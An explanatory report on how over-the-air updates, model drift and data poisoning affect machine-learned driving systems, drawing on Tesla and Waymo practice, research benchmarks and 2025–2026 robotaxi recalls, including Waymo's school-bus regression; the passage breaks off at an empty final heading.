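# Model drift and data poisoning in vehicles whose machine-learning systems are updated over the air

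## How does a learned model get into a car, and how is it replaced?

Many new cars, and all robotaxis, drive at least partly by machine learning. Engineers train a neural network on recorded examples of driving rather than write a rule for every situation. The training procedure adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs fit the examples. The manufacturer loads the trained network, called the model, into the car's computer and can later replace it through an over-the-air update, which delivers new software, including new model weights, over a wireless network.

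Some vehicles depend on the model more than others. An automated driving system does all the driving within a set operating domain, which covers conditions such as roads, speeds and weather. Waymo's robotaxis use such a system. A driver-assistance system steers, brakes or accelerates, but a human must supervise it at all times. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a driver-assistance system despite its name.

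A model that a company keeps replacing can fail in three ways. Model drift occurs when an unchanged model performs worse because its input data differ from its training data. An update regression occurs when a later version gets something wrong that an earlier version got right. Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of training data to change what a model learns.

### The learned parts

AI models in automated vehicles work out where the car is, interpret the moving scene, plan a path, control the vehicle and interact with the user, according to *AI, Machine Learning and Regulation* (2025) by the International Transport Forum (ITF), an intergovernmental body. Engineers usually divide the core of this work into perception (what is around the car), prediction (what other road users will do next) and planning (where the car should go).

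For a long time these were separate modules in a chain, each passing its result to the next. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains that this design gives every module a clear objective and makes its failures fairly easy to interpret. But developers may tune a perception module to score well at detecting objects, and that score is only weakly related to how well the car drives. The planner also receives a summary that leaves out details from the camera image. For example, a box marked "pedestrian" does not show that the pedestrian is looking at a phone.

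An end-to-end model is a driving system trained as one network, or as tightly joined networks, from sensor input to planned motion. The simplest kind turns a camera image directly into a steering command, but few current systems are that simple. Many still compute a bird's-eye map or a set of objects along the way. Guan and colleagues count these as end-to-end because training ties all the parts to the final driving plan. When the planned path is wrong, training adjusts the whole network, including the parts that handle perception.

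Waymo's design falls between using a separate model for each task and pure end-to-end driving. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes one large model with an encoder that fuses camera, lidar and radar data, a slower vision-language model for unusual scenes such as a burning vehicle ahead, and a decoder that predicts other road users' behavior and generates paths. Training adjusts all these parts together. The model also outputs explicit objects and road features, and a separate onboard layer checks each proposed path. In *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), Waymo says it started with separate models for pedestrians, cars and traffic lights, but they became unmaintainable at scale. It also rejects pure end-to-end driving because it is hard to see how such a system reached a decision. Waymo has a commercial interest in that argument,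 since rivals rely on end-to-end models. Much of the car industry is also moving toward end-to-end models, and *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) cites Rivian's plans and Mercedes-Benz's partnership with the chip company NVIDIA.

If the driving system is a chain of separate components, engineers can replace the traffic-light detector and concentrate their tests on traffic lights and whatever uses the detector's output, but if one training run adjusts the whole system, any behaviour may have changed.

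### One update, followed round the loop

The loop starts with cars recording their drives, which produces far more data than anyone could use. Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, put the fleet's output at the equivalent of 500 years of driving every day, the news site Teslarati reported in 2025. Software then picks out the most valuable samples. Waymo uses a learned evaluator, the Critic, to flag poor driving among millions of miles a week, and the company adds complaints and comments from riders and local people. Model drift enters the loop at this stage, as the streets change between model updates. For example, a model whose training data predate electric scooters has no category for them.

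Next, the selected recordings go to the company's servers, where people or software label them with the answers the model should learn to give. According to Shoeb, Nowzad and Gottschalk (2025), in *Adaptive Neural Networks for Intelligent Data-Driven Development*, human experts usually start by labelling a large "seed" dataset. The developers split it at random into a training set, a validation set for design choices and a test set for estimating how the model will perform once deployed. The estimate holds only if the car encounters the same mix of data on the road as in the test set, and the researchers expect the two to differ sooner or later. In later rounds, software does much of the labelling, as with Waymo's automatic labellers.

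Data poisoning happens during data collection and labelling. An attacker might stage a scene for passing cars to record, or alter files or labels on a server. At a United Nations meeting on vehicle rules in 2023, the carmakers' representative called "poisoned data" a major issue.

Waymo then generates better alternative behaviour for each flagged event and uses it as a training example. It also uses reinforcement learning, in which the model acts in a simulator and receives rewards or penalties. The resulting models are too big for a car, so Waymo trains smaller "student" models to reproduce what the large "teacher" models do, which is called distillation. It then installs a student in the car.

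An update can cause regressions, because training a model on a new skill can disturb weights that an old skill depended on. Regressions can be mundane. Teslarati's *Tesla refines Full Self-Driving, latest update impresses* (2025) reports that FSD v14.2.1 held up freeway traffic because it would not go more than 10 mph over the limit in its "Hurry" mode, and that the next release kept up with traffic again. This is one driver's impression, and Tesla may have changed the speed setting on purpose.

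Before release, Waymo runs the new version in simulation, has the Critic check the fixes and applies its safety framework. A company can also try a new model silently in cars, or send it to a few cars first. Established carmakers have slower procedures. For *An Industrial Experience Report about Challenges from Continuous Monitoring, Improvement, and Deployment*, a study led from Volvo Cars, Nouri, Berger and Törner (2022) interviewed eight practitioners. Any change requires an impact analysis to determine which parts of the system it affects and which safety work the team must redo. A hazard analysis takes weeks to months, and even a slightly different speed range would require a revised one. Companies are therefore tempted to release changes in batches, which delays both the fixes and the field data and presumably makes it harder to tell which change caused a regression.

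The approved model then has to be delivered to the car. *Lifecycle Management of Automotive Safety-Critical Over the Air Updates* (Guissouma, Hohl and colleagues, 2022) describes the process. The manufacturer packages the software with its configuration files and adds a digital signature so that the car can check who sent it. A server sends the package to a master control unit in the vehicle, which stores it and passes each part to the control unit that will run it. If an error occurs during installation, the car switches back to the old version, but this rollback will not be triggered by a model that installs correctly and drives worse.

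Cars then drive on the new weights and send back recordings used to train the next model. Waymo once relied heavily on data from human drivers, but its autonomous mileage now far exceeds its human-driven mileage. The current model's driving therefore helps determine which situations the next one learns from.

### What stays frozen

All the learning described so far happens in data centres. Between updates, all the weights of the driving model on board, for both perception and planning, are normally frozen, so the model does not learn as the car drives.

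How a learned model is installed and replaced depends partly on approval. Test results apply only to the version tested, and a model that kept changing afterwards would be a different model. In 2023, a UN working party discussed *Industry Position on usage of AI Machine Learning* (2023), a paper from CLEPA and OICA, the associations of parts suppliers and carmakers. The French expert welcomed the principle of validating software and then freezing it. The expert from the International Telecommunication Union went further and advised the group to consider a general ban on online learning, in which a product keeps learning while in use. UNECE's *Considerations on Artificial Intelligence in the context of road vehicles* (2024), the guidance that followed, adds that an update must not significantly modify a certified function without renewed certification.

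A car's behaviour can change even when its model's weights do not. Waymo continuously updates its maps and feeds them to the model as an input, so a new map can change the model's output. Cars can also store facts of their own. In Tesla's newest software, if a driver twice cancels the slowdown at a speed camera, the car saves that location and stops slowing there. It stores the location as a list entry that the owner can delete, and the network does not change.

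Engineers can also freeze part of a model during training. Shoeb and colleagues left an existing perception network unchanged and trained only a small added component for each new kind of object, partly because certification may limit changes to weights that have already passed. They tested this on public image datasets with 16 objects missing from the original training data, not in cars on the road. The industry still relies mostly on retraining.

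### Two kinds of fleet

A robotaxi operator owns its vehicles, so it knows what hardware each one carries, can update the whole fleet at once, and can keep a car in the depot if the installation fails. A carmaker, by contrast, has already sold its vehicles. They were bought in different years with different computers, they fall under different national rules, and some owners will leave an update waiting for weeks.

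Tesla began rolling out FSD v15 in the United States on November 21, 2026, to members of its Early Access Program, with wide release due in December, according to Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026). Tesla said it had upgraded every part of the end-to-end driving network. Elon Musk, its chief executive, had promised a model with roughly ten times as many parameters (essentially weights) as the previous one, though Tesla has not published the number. techAU's *Tesla FSD V15 is rolling out with new Reality View* adds that Tesla had been running v15 in its own robotaxis for months before releasing it to customers' cars.

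Among customer cars, independent trackers first logged v15 on Model Ys with Tesla's AI4 computer, also called Hardware 4. Older cars with Hardware 3 run a reduced version, v14.3 Lite, and Tesla has not said whether they will ever get v15. The obstacle is the older computer's memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can fetch data such as weights from memory. Teslarati's *Tesla FSD HW3 owners got the Elon Musk answer they've waited for* (2026) reports that Musk told shareholders on December 3 that the older computer has about one-eighth of AI4's effective bandwidth. A day later, Tesla introduced the system in China with another version, v14.3.8, and only on AI4 cars, according to Teslarati's *Tesla Assisted Driving gets partial approval in China, but it's still hands-on* (2026).

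There is no single "Tesla model" whose performance anyone could measure, because different cars may run different versions, and a regression in one version may be absent from another. Drift is a particular worry for older hardware, because a car whose computer cannot run new models keeps its old weights while the roads change.

In its announcement of the release, Tesla claimed "25x better handling of safety critical cases". In the release notes, the company credited a new vision encoder, the part of the network that turns camera images into internal signals, with improving "the critical intervention rate by 25x". One of its self-driving leads wrote that v15 was 25 times safer than v14 across the fleet. These are three different quantities. Tesla has not defined a critical intervention or given the baseline, and "v14" alone covers more than a year of builds. A 25-fold improvement could mean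 going from one critical intervention every 2,000 miles to one every 50,000, or from one every 20,000 miles to one every 500,000. Both starting points are hypothetical, but Tesla has published nothing that rules out either.

According to the release notes, Tesla trained the new encoder on millions of internet videos, so not all of its training data came from Tesla's own cars. This matters for poisoning because anyone can post videos online, though nobody has shown that using them did any harm here.

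### When an update is a recall

In the United States, a software update can legally be a recall, even if it is installed without a visit to a dealer. A manufacturer that finds a safety defect must notify owners, dealers and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, and must fix the defect free of charge, as NHTSA's brochure on recalls explains. These duties apply whether the fix is a new part or new software. The manufacturer must send owners a letter by first-class mail even when the update has already fixed their cars, according to Bloomberg Law's *Over the Air Recalls Carry Legal Risks for Auto Manufacturers*.

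Elon Musk has called the word "recall" outdated and inaccurate for over-the-air updates. He was objecting to a recall of 1.1 million Teslas that consisted of what he described as a tiny update (InsideEVs, *Elon Musk Says NHTSA Needs To Stop Calling OTA Updates Recalls*). The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith disagrees. In *Over-the-air updates and regulatory recalls* (2024), he keeps the term but separates physical recalls from "virtual" ones, which hardly inconvenience the owner and probably reach close to 100 percent of the affected cars. He points out that an easy fix does not reduce the original danger.

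Many updates are not recalls, because they make a reasonably safe system safer or change something unrelated to safety. Tesla presented v15 as an improvement of this kind. Recall records therefore list the defects that manufacturers have acknowledged, and a company can replace an entire driving model without appearing in them. Whether an update should be a recall is often disputed, and Smith expects the disputes to get worse as software does more of the driving. He also expects manufacturers to have to make decisions faster. A manufacturer that discovers a defect may have seconds to choose whether to switch the feature off, restrict it or leave it on until a fix is ready, and must then decide how much to test the fix before releasing it.

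## Why does a model that has not changed get worse?

A driving model with frozen weights treats the same input the same way on its last day in the car as on its first. If it starts to drive worse, either the inputs have changed or the right responses to them have. Statisticians describe both with one distribution. Let X be the input, for example a set of camera images, and Y the right answer, for example "pedestrian" or "stop here". The joint distribution P(X,Y) gives how often each input occurs together with each answer, and it has two factors:

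P(X,Y) = P(X) P(Y|X)

Model drift comes from a difference between P(X,Y) on the road and P(X,Y) in the training data. P(X,Y) is the product of P(X), which is how often each input occurs, and P(Y|X), which is how likely each answer is to be right for a given input.

### Changes in the world

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(X), changes, but the relationship between inputs and correct labels, P(Y|X), does not. Suppose a fleet starts to do more of its driving on rainy nights. A pedestrian in the rain should still be labeled a pedestrian, but the cars encounter more images on which their detector is less accurate.

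A small calculation gives the size of the effect. A detector finds 99% of pedestrians in easy conditions and 90% in hard ones, and hard conditions make up 10% of driving. If pedestrians are equally common in both, the share that the detector misses is

0.90 × 1% + 0.10 × 10% = 1.9%

Now hard conditions rise to 40% of driving, because winter has come or the company has moved into a rainier city:

0.60 × 1% + 0.40 × 10% = 4.6%

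The miss rate is now about 2.4 times what it was, although no weight has changed and the detector is exactly as good as before within each kind of condition. The increase of 2.7 percentage points is the rise in the share of hard conditions (30 points) multiplied by the gap between the two miss rates (9 points). A detector that had the same miss rate in all conditions would show no increase. A company can lower the miss rate by improving the detector in hard conditions or by keeping its cars out of them. In spring, hard conditions become less common and the miss rate returns to 1.9%, so a software update released in March may get credit for an improvement caused by the weather.

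The calculation needs a miss rate for every condition. For a condition that never appeared in the test data, no such rate exists.

A change in class frequency is easier to describe with the joint distribution split the other way, as P(Y) P(X|Y). P(Y) changes as some kinds of object become more common, while P(X|Y), what each kind looks like, stays the same. Suppose an electric scooter rider is three times as likely as a pedestrian to appear as a blurred, distant figure at the kerb. If 5% of the people at the roadside are on scooters, Bayes' rule gives a 14% chance that such a figure is a scooter rider. If 30% are, the chance is 56%. A model trained on the earlier mix will still classify the figure as a pedestrian, and the planner will allow for walking pace. The best guess for this image has changed even though scooters look the same, so a change in class frequency usually moves both P(X)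 and P(Y|X).

Concept drift is a change in the right answer for the same input. If a city bans right turns on red, a car turning right that sees a red light and an empty junction must now wait. With covariate shift, such as a rainy winter, the old training examples are still correct, and engineers only need to add more examples of driving in rain. After a rule change, some of the old examples are labeled with the wrong answer, and someone has to find and relabel them. Whether a case counts as concept drift also depends on the model's input. If the car's map records the new rule, the input has changed along with the answer, and a map update may be enough, provided the model has learned to use that kind of map entry.

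### Changes in the car

So far X has been the scene itself, but a model only receives what the sensors record of it. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, write the recorded version as X\* and add a third factor, P(X\*|X), to describe how recording turns X into X\*. Their work is about business software. In their main example, a model predicts which customers of a music-streaming service will cancel, and a broken database link fills in zeros for people who listen every day. In a car, a dirty lens, a worn lidar or a replacement camera mounted at a slightly different angle similarly changes the sensor data even when the street stays the same.

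More fog on the road means the model needs more foggy training images, but a fogged lens needs to be wiped. It can be hard to tell from the images alone which has happened, and mistaking one for the other does harm. Leest and colleagues tried to estimate the cancellation model's accuracy after a change by reweighting old, labelled data to match the new mix, as the pedestrian calculation does. They measured accuracy by F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1. When customers' behaviour really had changed, the estimates were off by 0.01 on average. When a simulated database fault had caused the change, they were off by 0.16, which was worse than assuming that nothing had happened (0.09). The experiment involved no cars, but I see no reason why the pedestrian calculation would be any more accurate for a fleet with dirty cameras.

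Replacing sensors is a more practical problem for carmakers, since they want to use one model in many vehicles. In *Neural Rendering for Sensor Adaptation in 3D Object Detection*, Embacher, Holtz and colleagues (2025) simulated the same kind of driving with the cameras of a subcompact car and with those of an SUV. Detectors trained on one set-up lost significant accuracy on the other, and the size of the loss depended on their architecture. Lidar has the same weakness. *Domain Adaptation for Different Sensor Configurations in 3D Object Detection* (2025) reports that a detector tuned to one arrangement of sensors often degrades severely on data from another. Both papers compare sensor layouts, so they do not show how fast a detector degrades as wear and dirt slowly build up on a single car.

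### How much do models lose?

An early and limited measurement comes from a simulator. In 2024, Hossain, Ahammed and colleagues, in *Impact Analysis of Data Drift Towards The Development of Safety-Critical Automotive System*, trained a detector on 1,613 simulated images of traffic signs in normal conditions. On held-out images of the same kind, 99.0% of its detections were correct. The researchers then tilted the signs, dimmed the light and added rain and fog, and the figure fell to 58.27%. A second model, trained on 4,296 images that included such conditions, reached 97.5% on the same test. (These are plain precision figures, the share of detections that are right, and not the stricter score that detection researchers call average precision.)

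The test set had four images of each of eight signs, so each image accounts for about three percentage points. The second model also had more than twice as many training images, and the extra ones came from the same simulator as the test images, with the same kinds of disturbance. The first model scored higher under a strict standard for placing the box (40.0%) than under a lenient one (38.0%), which should be impossible and looks like a mistake. I conclude from this study that the loss can be large and that training on the new conditions can recover much of it, but I would not apply the 58% figure to any real road.

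Real bad weather and darkness reduce detection accuracy by widely varying amounts. Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five detectors on 12,424 clear-day images from one driving dataset, BDD100K, and tested them on fog, rain, snow and night scenes from another, ACDC. In the worst case, at night, the detection score fell 62.90% below its clear-day value. The weakest design, a transformer called DETR, kept 69% of its clear-day score on average across the four conditions. Bus detection declined most and car detection least.

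Mahin and colleagues go too far in attributing the losses to the conditions alone, because the dataset changes along with the weather. ACDC's images come from different cameras and streets, and the test included no clear-day ACDC images to separate the two effects. The score also gives equal weight to cars, buses, trucks and people. The night images contain 2,000 cars but only 57 buses and 22 trucks, so half of the night score depends on 79 vehicles. Any improvement in bad weather also counts as a drop of zero.

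An unchanged model's results can also improve. *Beyond the Snowflakes* (2026) analyzes lidar detection in some of the heaviest snowfall in any driving dataset, recorded over several years in Michigan's Upper Peninsula. It reports that detection can get better as the snow gets heavier, because the complexity of the objects matters more than that of the surroundings. If the drives in the worst snow happen to contain easier objects, the score goes up. The pedestrian example used "hard conditions" as a convenient label, but real weather categories may not match the conditions in which a model makes the most errors.

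For whole driving systems, the better evidence is about how they perform in unfamiliar places. Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026), in *Don't Test Where You Trained*, examined NAVSIM, a standard benchmark of recorded drives in four cities, and found that 89.6% of its test scenes lie within 4 metres of a training scene. They cut this overlap to 0.2% by dividing the map into separate regions for training and testing. They then trained each planner once on the original training set and once on the new one, and compared the two versions on the same 7,941 scenes. Neither version had trained on those scenes, but the one trained on the original set had often trained on other drives through the same streets.

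| Planner | Trained on original split | Trained on separate regions | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive (cameras and lidar) | 87.45 | 81.39 | 6.1 |
| Latent TransFuser (cameras) | 81.02 | 77.19 | 3.8 |
| DrivoR (cameras) | 93.16 | 89.72 | 3.4 |
| Ego-MLP (no cameras or lidar) | 64.34 | 62.82 | 1.5 |

The scores are out of 100 and fall when a planned path leaves the road, hits or nearly hits something, or makes too little progress. Ego-MLP uses only the car's own motion and cannot recognise a place, so its 1.5-point loss gives an idea of how much of the loss comes from having a different training set. Most of the rest comes from scenes that go completely wrong. For DiffusionDrive, the six-point drop in the average score hides a near doubling in the share of scenes scoring zero, from 5.4% to 10.6%. The average over its other scenes fell by only 1.4 points.

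The loss was also concentrated where an original training drive had passed the same spot in the same direction. For DiffusionDrive, it was 6.9 points at those places and 0.7 elsewhere. Models trained on the original split also drew road layouts that were outside every camera's view. Poh and colleagues conclude that the models had memorised locations. If so, rebuilding a junction should make a planner that had memorised the old layout perform worse, though they did not test that.

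Poh and colleagues also trained DiffusionDrive and Latent TransFuser without any data from Pittsburgh. Both lost about 11 points there and less than one point in the other cities. Löwens and colleagues had earlier trained DrivoR without Pittsburgh data and found no drop, and they considered memorisation an unlikely explanation for driving scores. They used a different planner, and their test included computer-rendered views from positions off the recorded path, where a memorised drive may be less useful. Poh and colleagues leave open whether their result would hold on such views.

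Moving a model to another continent produces larger changes. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) tested SparseDrive, a planner trained only on data from Boston, in three districts of Singapore. The average distance between the planned path and the human driver's rose from 0.61 metres to between 1.06 and 1.32 metres. The share of planned paths that would have hit something rose from 0.01% to between 0.10% and 0.51%. This is partly concept drift, because people in Singapore drive on the left, so a similar-looking road can require driving on the other side. The Boston results probably make the planner look better than it is. They use the nuScenes dataset, and Poh and colleagues cite earlier work that found about 85% of its standard test data overlaps geographically with the training data.

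The researchers then let the model adapt while in use, which recovered 10% to 36% of the lost path accuracy, but cars with frozen weights cannot adapt this way.

The experiments ran all of these planners on recordings, where a bad plan has no consequences. They also compared different places or kinds of weather, so a fleet operator can't use the results to work out how much worse a deployed model gets between, say, March and September.

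### Smoke, floods and closed freeways

Evidence from public roads includes three sets of recalls in 2026, which involved robotaxis that mishandled smoke, floodwater and freeway construction. In their recall notices, the companies described software defects and never mentioned drift, and the space for describing the cause is blank in the three original filings. Readers can therefore only infer whether the world had changed, the operating domain had grown, or the software had always handled these conditions poorly.

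NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) contains the simplest case, reported by Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company. On June 20, an empty Zoox car drove into a fire scene that was hidden by heavy smoke and not yet marked off with cones. The car braked hard while trying to steer away, stopped, and then reversed under the guidance of a remote operator. Zoox found no similar events and no injuries. It recalled all 105 vehicles and on July 15 sent them software with better smoke detection.

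Fires are not new, and Zoox did not mention any recent expansion, so the most likely explanation is that the software had always handled heavy smoke poorly. The recall applies to software on the road since April 23, so an earlier version may have handled smoke better, but Zoox did not compare versions in the notice. One event is also too few to establish a trend. The usual 95% interval around a count of one runs from about 0.03 to 5.6 expected events, so the underlying risk could have been rising, falling or flat. Regulators were looking at a wider problem by then. A week before the recall, the top US auto-safety official had described a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with first responders, according to Reuters' *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026).

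Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles over their handling of flooded roads, five months after recalling its cars for moving off while a school bus's lights were still flashing. On April 20, an empty Waymo robotaxi in San Antonio reached a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. Waymo states in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that the car detected water that might be impassable and continued at reduced speed. Traffic Technology Today reported that the current swept the car into Salado Creek and that recovering it took four days. Another empty Waymo had to be pulled from high water in the same city on April 4.

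The car detected the water but chose the wrong response, which again suggests a case that the software had never handled well. But the operating domain had also grown. Baron's list of the places Waymo served in November 2025, in *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*, does not include San Antonio. The two explanations combine as in the pedestrian arithmetic. A high failure rate in some condition does little damage while the condition is rare, and expansion into a city with flash floods makes it more common.

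On the day of the accident, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from faster roads that were likely to flood. This interim remedy was meant to reduce how often the cars encountered flooding, and it left changes to how they respond to flooding for later. NHTSA (2026) noted that the final remedy was still missing and required an amended report.

Keeping cars out of floods depends on knowing where the floods will be. On May 20, a downpour in Atlanta trapped an empty Waymo before the National Weather Service had issued any warning and before the company's own triggers had taken effect (FOX 5 Atlanta, *Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour traps driverless car*). Waymo paused service in six southern cities that month (AccuWeather, *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents*, 2026). In November, it also paused service in San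 Francisco after several cars got stuck in flooded streets and held up traffic (Campbell, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, 2026).

Growth of the operating domain best explains Waymo's construction-zone recall. Waymo began offering public freeway rides in the Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025. Its co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, said at the time that on freeways "the edge cases are different", and an engineering director named construction as one of the differences. The incidents began five months later. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 of them. In six, in Phoenix on April 11 and 19, cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones. In the other seven, in the Bay Area on May 18, cars drove between the cones that closed a lane.

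Waymo said in the notice, which covered 3,871 vehicles, that the system might fail to recognise the construction zone or might give too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. Only the first problem resembles the losses in the experiments, where a model is given images unlike its training data. The second is an error in weighing dangers, and more pictures of cones would not necessarily correct it. Waymo had sent its cars into conditions that their software handled poorly, though the conditions themselves had hardly changed, since freeway construction is not new.

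Waymo began installing new software on June 16, resumed freeway driving on June 25, and had updated every driverless car by June 29. In August it expanded its service area across Sacramento, the Bay Area and San Diego, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026). On November 5, three robotaxis entered a construction closure on US 101, and the next day another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic. California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways on November 11. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles pointed out that Waymo had already taken corrective action after similar incidents in May, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

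Waymo filed another recall on November 19, covering 4,488 vehicles, over "closed freeway lanes". It had counted eight incidents between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9, none with a collision or injury, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). The company had no final remedy and took its cars off freeways nationwide. There were 11 incidents in 40 days, compared with 13 in 38 days in the spring. But Waymo had restricted freeway driving for part of the spring period, had a larger fleet by autumn, and defined the problem differently in the two recalls. Without the freeway mileage for each period, the counts are not enough to tell whether the June software helped.

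## How can an update make driving worse?

In December 2025 Waymo recalled 3,067 robotaxis because a software release had caused them to drive past stopped school buses. This update regression is unusually well documented because Waymo identified the release, the change that caused the problem, and the older feature that the change disrupted.

### The school-bus recall

Drivers in Texas must stop and stay stopped when they meet a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out (a small stop sign that swings from the side of the bus). Waymo's cars could do that. They also had features to keep them from holding up "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses, for example by blocking a city bus that is trying to pull out.

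According to Waymo's recall filing (NHTSA number 25E084), the two behaviours could conflict when the driving system, while yielding to a school bus, determined that it might be blocking that bus or another priority vehicle. After correctly slowing or stopping, the car would drive on a moment later to get out of the way, while the bus's lights were still flashing.

The priority-vehicle features already existed, but according to Waymo, the fault appeared only with the driverless release of August 20, 2025, which changed how the system predicts what other road users intend to do.

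Waymo gives no figures for this, but invented ones show how it could happen. Suppose the car moves off when the system estimates a more than 50% chance that a priority vehicle is waiting for it to clear the road. If a new prediction method raises the estimate for a stopped school bus from 30% to 60%, the car will move off where it previously stayed put. The new method may be more accurate across all traffic, since the driver of a stopped school bus does intend to drive off again soon, but the 50% threshold was safe only with the old predictions.

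It is unclear from the filing whether the new prediction method came from retraining a network or changing ordinary code. Waymo has described its prediction of other road users as learned, so retraining seems likely. The distinction makes little difference to the mechanism, since a hand-written rule and a network can both depend on how a learned model behaves.

The August release reached most of the fleet in mid-September. On September 22, a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus, then drove on before the stop arm had folded back. Waymo's monitoring detected this, and the company later identified it as the first known event. The first related traffic citation came on September 25. In October, engineers investigated a rising rate of such events, found the cause and wrote a correction. On October 30, Waymo's Field Safety Committee decided to release it as a hotfix, ahead of the normal schedule,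 and the cars received it in stages between November 5 and November 17. The committee made its decision 38 days after the first known event, and the last car was repaired 18 days after that.

On November 24, NHTSA emailed Waymo to ask about a software fix and about a request from Austin's school district that Waymo stop driving at pick-up and drop-off times (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo's Safety Board did not decide on a recall until December 2, after reviewing how often human drivers pass school buses illegally. When Waymo filed the recall notice on December 10, every affected car had been running the new software for at least three weeks. Waymo reported no collisions and 12 related citations.

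Those citations fell within about seven weeks. NHTSA put the fleet's driving at roughly two million miles a week, which works out to one citation per 1.2 million miles. The fault occurred more often than that, because a citation requires a camera or a police officer. Even so, a fault this rare barely changes any average over all driving, and extensive test driving could miss it.

The August release also coincided with the return to school, and a robotaxi meets far more school buses in September than in July. Illegal passes would have become more common that autumn even with unchanged software, just as a pedestrian detector misses more people in winter. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta* (2025) reports six cases in that city "since May", three months before the release. The incident that led NHTSA to open its investigation on October 17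 also looks rather different from the one in Waymo's filing. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) describes a car that came out of a side street, crossed in front of the bus near children getting off, and turned left around it.

Waymo's account of the regression is credible because its engineers traced the behaviour to a specific change, rather than relying only on a before-and-after count. But this does not show that the August release was responsible for every Waymo that passed a school bus in 2025.

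### Did the hotfix work?

Austin ISD had good records because its school buses carry cameras. Its letter to Waymo of November 20, 2025, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code*, lists 19 violations since the start of the school year, about 1.5 a week. Five came after November 5, the day Waymo wrote to assure the district that software updates were in place. In one of those five, a car drove past the bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road.

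The district concluded that the updates were not working, but some of those five cars may still have had the old software, because the rollout began on November 5 and lasted until November 17. On December 3, NHTSA asked Waymo which software version was installed in each car, which is needed to determine whether the updates had failed. It also asked how many times each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus, which is needed to calculate the rate of violations.

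The unfinished rollout cannot explain the later incidents. The district reported another on December 1, involving a bus that was loading children, according to a Reuters story in the AI Incident Database. That month Waymo collected data on the district's buses, apparently to improve how its cars recognise the buses' signals, Pickford, a school police official, told The Texas Tribune (2026). School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that the total had reached 24 incidents by mid-January.

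The Austin numbers don't show whether the fix helped. There were five more violations in the next eight weeks, compared with 1.5 a week before, but holidays probably closed the schools for about three of those weeks. At the old rate, the five remaining school weeks would have produced 7.5 violations on average, and five or fewer would occur by chance about a quarter of the time.

They may also mix different faults. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, opened an investigation on January 23, 2026 (Education Week, 2026). *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (NTSB, 2026) gives preliminary findings that an empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus on East Oltorf Street in Austin on the morning of January 12. It then sent a remote assistant the question "is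 this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past two extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

The car stopped and waited, then left after a person gave it a wrong answer. This is different from the fault in the recall filing, and the violation would still have happened even if a hotfix to the priority-vehicle feature had worked perfectly. The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause for this or the other Austin incidents.

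On November 6, 2026, NHTSA closed its original evaluation and opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether a recall remedy was adequate. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes the regulator's finding that "a majority of incidents" came after the remedy date. NHTSA has kept the total number of incidents confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

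The finding that a majority of the incidents happened after November 17 is weaker evidence against the fix than it sounds, because the period after that date was much longer. There were about nine school weeks between mid-September 2025, when the faulty release was widely in use, and November 17, and roughly 35 between then and the opening of the query. If NHTSA's count covers the whole period, a fix that removed 70% of weekly incidents would still leave slightly more of them after November 17 than before it, even without any growth in the fleet. The finding does establish that Waymo's cars kept passing stopped school buses after the whole fleet had the new software. The public does not know how often they did so per bus encountered.

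The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports Waymo's reply that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. If that is correct, it is some evidence of improvement, because the period includes the first months of the new school year as well as the summer holidays. But citations cover only the violations that somebody recorded and decided to punish. EcoloAuto's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées aux autobus scolaires* reports that Waymo will answer NHTSA's questions and favours more discussion of how recall procedures should apply to software that keeps changing.

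Waymo had made another defence a year earlier, when it announced the recall. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* reports that the company said its updated cars handled these situations better than human drivers do. That may be true, and the drivers of the five other vehicles on East Oltorf Street behaved badly. But a car can drive better than a human and still drive worse than it did before an update, so detecting a regression requires comparing the new version with the previous one.

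### A better part in the wrong system

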